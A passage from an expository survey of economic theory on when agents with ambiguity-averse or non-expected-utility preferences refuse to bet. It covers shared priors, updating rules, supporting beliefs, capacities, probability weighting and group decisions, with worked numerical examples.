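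In his example, both agents are risk neutral, so the second step changes nothing. Agent 1 has the same signals and posteriors as above and consumes (1, 3, 3, 1). After {1, 2}, the worst posterior gives state 1 a probability of 1/2, and consumption is worth 2. After {3, 4}, the worst posterior gives state 3 a probability of 1/4, and consumption is worth 1.5. The hull contains every distribution in which states 1 and 2 are equally likely and state 4 is three times as likely as state 3. Agent 2 learns nothing and believes (1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 3/8), which is in the hull, so there is no trade. Kajii and Ui's condition would keep only (0, 0, 1/4, 3/4) for agent 1. This differs from agent 2's belief, so their condition could not determine whether the agents trade.

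### Why the updating rule matters

These conditions take the posteriors as given, but there is more than one way to derive them from a set of priors. Under full Bayesian updating, the agent conditions every prior on the signal. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent conditions only the priors that gave the observed signal the highest probability.

With full Bayesian updating, each of an agent's priors remains compatible with his or her posteriors, so a shared prior still rules out betting after the signals if the agents start fully insured. With maximum-likelihood updating, an agent may use different priors after different signals, so a shared prior may not remain compatible with the agents' posteriors.

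Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors*, give an example in which this leads to open disagreement. Both agents have the same set of priors, which contains

((1 + t)/5, 2t/5, (2 − 2t)/5, (2 − t)/5) for every t from 0 to 1.

Agent 1 learns {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent 2 learns {1, 3} or {2, 4}. If agent 1 learns {1, 2}, the most likely prior has t = 1 and gives states 1 and 2 equal probability. If agent 1 learns {3, 4}, the most likely prior has t = 0 and gives states 3 and 4 equal probability. Agent 1 therefore gives the event {1, 4} probability 1/2 in either case. The same calculation for agent 2 gives 1/3 in either case.

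The agents started with identical sets of priors, and it is now common knowledge that one gives the event 1/2 and the other 1/3. They can bet on it at any price in between. If they had used full Bayesian updating, after either signal agent 1's range for the event would have been 1/2 to 1 and agent 2's 1/3 to 1, so they would not have bet. More generally, Kajii and Ui extend Aumann's theorem to sets of posteriors. If some distribution is compatible with everyone's posteriors, and each agent's range for an event is the same after every signal, then any two agents' ranges must overlap, but they don't have to be equal.

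Full Bayesian updating does not prevent all trade when agents start with risky incomes. Suppose both agents are risk neutral and have the set of priors from the earlier example, in which states 1 and 3 each had probability 1/6. Agent 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent 2 learns nothing. Agent 1 consumes (1, 3, 1, 3) and agent 2 consumes (3, 1, 3, 1). Before the signal, states 1 and 3 have a combined probability of 1/3 under every prior, so agent 1's plan is worth 7/3 and agent 2's is worth 5/3. These values add up to 4, the total consumption in each state, so there is nothing to gain from trade.

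After either signal, however, agent 1 fears that low consumption has a probability of 1/2 and values the plan at only 2. Agent 2 can offer a sure 2.1 in exchange for it and keep a sure 1.9, which makes both better off. Milgrom and Stokey's conclusion fails here, but the agents trade to get rid of uncertainty that the signal made worse, not to bet.

Agent 1 would have rejected 2.1 before the signal and accepts it after every signal. Epstein and Schneider (2003) and Wakai (2002) found a condition, rectangularity, that rules out such reversals. It requires the set of priors to include every distribution that combines one prior's probabilities for the signals with any of the agent's posteriors after each signal. Kajii and Ui note that both updating rules then give the same posteriors, and Wakai showed that the no-trade theorem holds from any starting allocation. But rectangularity can require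 a much larger set of priors. Agent 1, who knew that states 1 and 3 together had probability 1/3, would have to treat 1/2 as possible too.

### Can the absence of trade reveal a common starting point?

If agents have single priors and no trade is acceptable after every signal, they could all have started from the same preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2024), in *(Un-)Common Preferences, Ambiguity, and Coordination*, study common starting preferences within a wide class that includes maxmin expected utility. They look for a single preference, held before the signals, that is consistent with every agent's later choices. Under this preference, for each agent, an asset's value must equal the value of receiving, in each state, what that agent would consider the asset worth after the signal.

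To test for such a preference, they let the agents value an asset in turn, each valuing the amounts the previous agent arrived at. Under fairly general conditions, these valuations converge to a constant. A common starting preference exists exactly when the constant is the same for every order of the agents.

The last example fails this test. Suppose the asset is agent 1's plan (1, 3, 1, 3). If agent 1 goes first, the asset is worth 2 after either signal, and agent 2 values a sure 2 at 2. If agent 2 goes first, the asset is worth 7/3, and agent 1 leaves that value unchanged. The agents therefore have no common starting preference in this sense, although they have the same set of priors and would not bet if they were fully insured.

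In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2023) give two reasons why the absence of trade reveals less here than under expected utility. First, the value of owing an asset is not simply minus the value of owning it, so looking for trades from a neutral starting position isn't enough. Second, the value of a combination of assets can differ from the sum of their separate values, so a swap between two people may fail where an exchange among many would succeed. They prove that two types of agent have a common starting preference if large groups of them could never all gain from trade after every signal, whatever assets each person initially held. The main text of the 2024 version omits these results.

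## Which assumptions the result needs

Billot and colleagues proved their theorem for risk-averse maxmin agents who divide a total that is the same in every state. Later work has changed these assumptions one at a time. The link between shared beliefs and the absence of betting holds for many other kinds of preference, but for some of them, agents share a belief only if their beliefs are identical, as with expected utility.

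### Supporting beliefs

Several models of ambiguity aversion don't use a set of priors like P_i, so sharing a prior needs a more general definition. *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade* (Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki, 2008) infers beliefs from the trades an agent turns down. A distribution p is a supporting belief at a sure amount x if every plan the agent likes at least as much as x has a mean of at least x under p. So any trade the agent strictly prefers to keeping x has a positive expected value under p.

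The theorem's four claims remain equivalent for a broad class of preferences when supporting beliefs replace priors. Agents must prefer more to less, their preferences must be continuous and strictly convex, and each agent's supporting beliefs must be the same at every sure amount. Strict convexity means that averaging two different but equally good plans, state by state, gives a better plan.

The averaging argument still works under these conditions. Suppose the agents share a supporting belief π, and replace an agent's risky plan by its mean c̄ under π. She cannot strictly prefer the risky plan, because its mean would then have to exceed c̄. She cannot be indifferent either, because a plan halfway between the two would be better than c̄ and still have the mean c̄. For the other direction, Rigotti and colleagues use the second welfare theorem. It guarantees that an efficient allocation has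 prices at which nobody can afford anything better. If the allocation fully insures everyone, rescaling these prices to add up to one gives a supporting belief for every agent.

The supporting beliefs at a sure amount depend on the model:

| Model | Value of a plan | Supporting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected utility under one prior | That prior |
| Maxmin | Lowest expected utility over a set of priors | Every prior in the set |
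| Variational | Lowest sum of expected utility and a cost c(p), over all distributions p | Every distribution with zero cost |
| Smooth | Average of a concave function of expected utility, over the priors that might be right | The average prior |

### The kink at certainty

Suppose Ann and Bob both think the probability of rain is either 0.4 or 0.6. Ann considers the two values equally likely, so her average is 0.50. Bob gives 0.6 a weight of 0.55, so his average is 0.51. If they have smooth preferences, Bob will buy a few tickets on rain from Ann at 0.505, however much both dislike ambiguity. If they were instead maxmin agents whose priors ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, they would not bet.

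The models differ in how much ambiguity lowers the value of a small bet. For a smooth agent, the reduction grows with the square of the number of tickets, as the reduction from risk does, so it is negligible for a small enough bet. A maxmin buyer uses the probability 0.4 from the first ticket on, so the reduction grows in proportion to the number of tickets, and buying fewer tickets doesn't make it negligible. On a graph of consumption in the two states, the maxmin agent's indifference curves have a kink where consumption is equal.

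Ambiguity aversion alone therefore does not let people disagree without betting. In the smooth model, it makes bets smaller, so transaction costs may prevent more of them, but any difference between average priors still creates a reason to bet. Variational agents can disagree without betting only if several distributions have zero cost. Under the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, for example, the cost rises with distance from a reference distribution, so only that distribution has zero cost, and agents must share it to avoid betting.

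### Incomplete preferences and capacities

Bewley's agents also have sets of priors, but they prefer one plan to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior. If they start from a sure amount, they accept the same trades as maxmin agents. As Nakamura notes, full insurance is therefore Pareto optimal under the same condition, that all agents share at least one prior.

However, full insurance need not be the only Pareto optimal outcome for Bewley agents. Suppose two agents both give rain a probability range from 0.4 to 0.6, and one holds a small ticket that the other must pay if it rains. Maxmin agents would cancel the ticket at a price between about 0.4 and 0.6, since that removes uncertainty for both. A Bewley holder wants about 0.6, because the ticket is worth that much under one of her priors, but a Bewley issuer will pay only about 0.4, so they leave the bet in place.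 Claim (ii) of the theorem therefore fails for these Bewley agents even though they have identical beliefs.

Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon extended their result to capacities in *Sharing beliefs and the absence of betting in the Choquet expected utility model* (2002). A Choquet expected utility agent ranks outcomes and weights them with a capacity. If the capacity is convex, this is the same as maxmin over its core. They found, without assuming convexity, that in a large economy Pareto optimal allocations provide full insurance exactly when the cores of the agents' capacities share a distribution.

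Here a large economy has a continuum of agents of each type. An agent with a non-convex capacity may prefer either of two risky plans to their average. In a large group of such agents, half can take one plan and half the other. The group's consumption per head then equals the average of the two plans, although no agent consumes that average, and the group behaves as if its preferences were convex.

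Identical capacities do not guarantee a shared prior. Suppose two agents both assign a weight of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. The core is empty, since no probability distribution can give both events at least 0.6. At even odds, each agent prefers betting on either side to not betting, so one can bet on rain and the other against it.

### Agents who sometimes like uncertainty

Convexity requires people to prefer averages, but they do not always do so. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2018), in *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large*, cite evidence that investors sometimes seek risk, and experiments in which people's choices seem ambiguity averse but violate convexity. They replace convexity with a weaker condition, strict pseudoconcavity at certainty. An agent's attitude to very small trades around a sure amount x implies one or more local probabilities. The condition requires her to strictly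 prefer x to every other plan whose mean is x under at least one of these probabilities.

The condition restricts only comparisons between sure amounts and risky plans, the only comparisons used in the averaging argument. Agents may still like uncertainty when they compare two risky plans. In one example, an agent whose income is already risky would accept a trade that makes it more volatile, yet every efficient allocation still provides full insurance.

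Ghirardato and Siniscalchi also let supporting beliefs vary with the sure amount. Full insurance is then efficient for every division of the total exactly when the agents share a supporting belief at each division. Finding one efficient full-insurance allocation no longer proves that the others are efficient, because an agent's supporting beliefs might change as the agent becomes richer or poorer.

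Another of their examples fails the condition. Agent 1 values consumption of h_1 in state 1 and h_2 in state 2 at the larger of

- (½√h_1 + ½√h_2)², and
- ε plus the lowest mean of the plan when the probability of state 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

Agent 2 is risk neutral and gives state 1 a probability of 1/3. Suppose ε is 5 and agent 1 has a sure 100, which she values at 105. The second formula applies near certainty, and 1/3 lies inside agent 1's range, so no small bet benefits both agents. But (200, 50) also has a mean of 100 under agent 2's probability, and agent 1 values it at 112.5. If agent 2 can cover the loss, agent 1 can exchange her 100 for (200, 50) and make a small payment to agent 2, and both gain. With convex preferences, agents who have no mutually beneficial small bet have no large one either, but this can fail without convexity or a substitute for it.

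Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, study agents who mind ambiguity less as the utility at stake is scaled up, a pattern called decreasing relative ambiguity aversion. They cite an experiment by Baillon and Placido in which almost half the subjects showed this pattern. In their example, two identical agents each have a sure 0.5, which they value at 0.5. Both agents value each of the plans (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) at 0.512, so both gain if each takes one of them.

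An example from Fabbri and colleagues is consistent with the equivalence, although they conclude from it that agents with decreasing relative ambiguity aversion may bet even if they share beliefs. The agents in the example have no supporting belief to share. They strictly prefer each of two risky plans to a sure 0.5, so a supporting belief would have to give both plans a mean above 0.5, and no distribution does. The example also depends on agents who like ambiguity when they start from certainty. Smooth agents can have decreasing relative ambiguity aversion and still have strictly convex preferences, in which case a shared average prior rules out betting.

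### Betting when everyone knows the odds

In *Betting under Common Beliefs*, Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026) consider agents who all accept the same probabilities. All but one maximise expected utility. The exception has rank-dependent utility, which means she distorts probabilities according to how good the outcomes are. If a plan has two outcomes and the better one has probability p, she gives the better one weight T(p) and the worse one weight 1 − T(p). The function T rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1.

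One common choice, due to Prelec, is T(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α = 0.8, a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of about 0.142. Suppose this agent pays 0.12 for a ticket that pays 1 if an event with that probability occurs. By her own weights she gains about 0.022, and the seller expects to gain 0.02. If the stake is small, both are better off, even though they agree that the event has a 10% chance.

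A convex T cannot produce such a bet. Its graph lies on or below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so T(p) is never greater than p. When the agent buys a ticket on an event with probability p, she gives winning a weight of at most p. When she sells one, she wins if the event does not happen. She gives this a weight of at most 1 − p, so losing has a weight of at least p. She therefore buys only at prices below p and sells only at prices above p, and no expected-utility agent will take the other side.

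The same reasoning applies to more complicated trades. If T(p) never exceeds p, the agent values a plan at no more than its expected utility under the common probabilities. This is the first inequality in the averaging proof, so full insurance follows. In terms of capacities, the common distribution belongs to the core of her distorted probabilities.

When T exceeds p somewhere, efficient allocations can combine insurance and betting. In a three-agent example with α = 0.8, Beißner and colleagues find that consumption is constant on an event with probability about 0.9. Outside that event, the rank-dependent agent has a small chance of a large gain. With α = 1.2, she underweights rare events and takes on a small chance of a large loss instead. They treat the distortion as a failure to pursue her own interests, and consider a planner who pays for statistical education to reduce it.

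Beißner and colleagues suggest that the standard model may predict betting badly because people distort known probabilities, as in Allais's paradoxes, rather than because they dislike unknown ones, as in Ellsberg's. But ambiguity aversion can explain why people with different beliefs do not bet. When everyone has the same beliefs, expected utility already predicts no betting, so probability weighting can only add some. Probability weighting therefore seems to explain why people buy long shots with published odds better than it explains why they bet so rarely.

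If people's probabilities differ, though, a convex distortion could help explain why they rarely bet. With T(p) = p², an agent who considers rain 50% likely buys a ticket that pays 1 if it rains only below 0.25 and sells one only above 0.75, much like a maxmin agent with that range of probabilities. Ellsberg's urns could be used to distinguish the two agents, since the distortion would also make the first reluctant to bet on the urn with known contents.

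### When the total varies

If the total differs between states, the agents cannot all be fully insured. Strzalecki and Werner (2011), in *Efficient Allocations under Ambiguity*, ask whether two weaker properties of efficient allocations survive:

- each agent's consumption is the same in any two states with the same total;
- nobody's consumption falls when the total rises.

For risk-averse expected-utility agents, the first property holds if they agree on the probabilities within each group of states that have the same total, even if they disagree about how likely each group is. The second property holds if they agree on all probabilities.

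A shared prior guarantees neither property for maxmin agents, because an agent who bears risk uses only the priors that are worst for her current consumption. In a made-up example, the total is 200 in states 1 and 2 and 100 in state 3. Agent 1's set of priors is the line segment from (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) to (0.30, 0.20, 0.50), and agent 2 has the single prior (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). If the total were the same in every state, they would not bet.

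Now suppose each agent consumes the same amount in states 1 and 2 and less in state 3. Agent 1's worst prior is (0.30, 0.20, 0.50), which makes state 1 more likely than state 2, while agent 2 gives each of these states probability 0.35. Agent 1 can buy a ticket from agent 2 for 0.55 that pays 1 in state 1, with the bet called off in state 3. She expects to gain 0.30 × 0.45 − 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.025, and agent 2 expects to gain 0.35 × 0.55 − 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.035. After the bet, each agent consumes different amounts in states 1 and 2, although total consumption is the same in both.

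Strzalecki and Werner define conditional beliefs to deal with this. For a maxmin agent, these come from taking the priors that are worst for a plan with constant consumption within each group of states, then conditioning them on the group. The first property holds exactly when the agents share a conditional belief for every group of states with the same total. The second holds if they also share one for every event made by merging such groups, which is a much stronger requirement. In practice, individual consumption often does not move with the total. Economists usually explain this by missing markets or contracts that are hard to enforce, and Strzalecki and Werner suggest ambiguity as another possible reason.

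### When there are many states

The theorem concerns whether any improvement exists, however small. Echenique and Pourbabaee (2026), in *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, count only improvements in which everyone would still gain after losing a fraction ε of their new consumption in every state. The fraction could represent transaction costs.

Suppose the total is constant and two agents can make such a trade. In a result first posted in 2024, Echenique and Pourbabaee prove that at least one agent's set of supporting beliefs must then take up no more than

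½ × exp(−cε√S)

of the volume of all distributions over the S states, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on the economy. The reason is geometric. A worthwhile trade requires a minimum distance between the two sets. In high dimensions, most of the volume of the set of all distributions lies close to any surface that cuts it in half, so two sets with a fixed gap between them cannot both be large. With more than two agents, the bound applies however one divides them into two groups. In at least one group, the beliefs that all members share must have a small volume.

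An agent can be extremely cautious and still have a set of priors with a small volume, although Echenique and Pourbabaee interpret a small set as a sign that she is close to neutral towards ambiguity. Suppose her priors are all the mixtures that give 10% weight to a fixed distribution and 90% to any distribution. With 100 states, her set takes up only 0.9^99 of the total volume, or about 0.003%. Two such agents always share a prior, even if their fixed distributions differ completely, so they never bet. A small set is necessary for a worthwhile trade when there are many states, but it is only weak evidence that one exists. Echenique and Pourbabaee connect volume with ambiguity aversion by assuming that the set is equally wide in every direction.

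Their result also depends on keeping ε fixed as the number of states, S, grows. If ε shrank in proportion to 1/√S, the bound would stop falling. They defend a fixed ε by arguing that a 5% gain means the same in a market with many assets as in one with few.

### From bets to group decisions

Shared priors also matter to a planner who has to choose for people with different beliefs. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) assume that everyone, including the planner, has Bewley preferences. They require the planner to prefer one policy to another whenever every individual does. They also assume that tastes are diverse enough that, for each individual, there is a pair of sure outcomes between which only that individual has a preference.

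Under these assumptions, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and every prior the planner uses must belong to the set of priors of every individual with positive weight. In an example from climate policy, the French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. A European planner who gives weight to both must use probabilities between 40% and 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the planner would have to ignore one of the governments.

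If individuals share no prior, the planner cannot follow both the weighted sum of their utilities and their unanimous preferences. By the betting theorem, there are bets that everyone prefers to no bet, and one can choose the payoffs so that the weighted sum does not change in any state. If everyone then loses a small enough amount of utility, they all still prefer the bet, but the weighted sum is lower in every state than it would be without the bet.

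Danan and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker rule, which requires the planner to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone values the outcomes the same way. The planner may then use any weighted average of the individuals' priors. In the climate example, this allows any probability from 10% to 60%, whether or not the two ranges overlap.

Nakamura lets individuals consider some priors more plausible than others. Each distribution p has a cost c(p), which is zero for the most plausible ones, and an individual prefers f to g if

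E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p.

The planner can give everyone positive weight only if some distribution is most plausible (has zero cost) for all of them, not merely possible. Suppose both governments entertain every probability from 10% to 60%, but the French find 30% the most plausible and the British 31%. The planner must then give one of them zero weight. Variational agents need the same kind of agreement to avoid betting.
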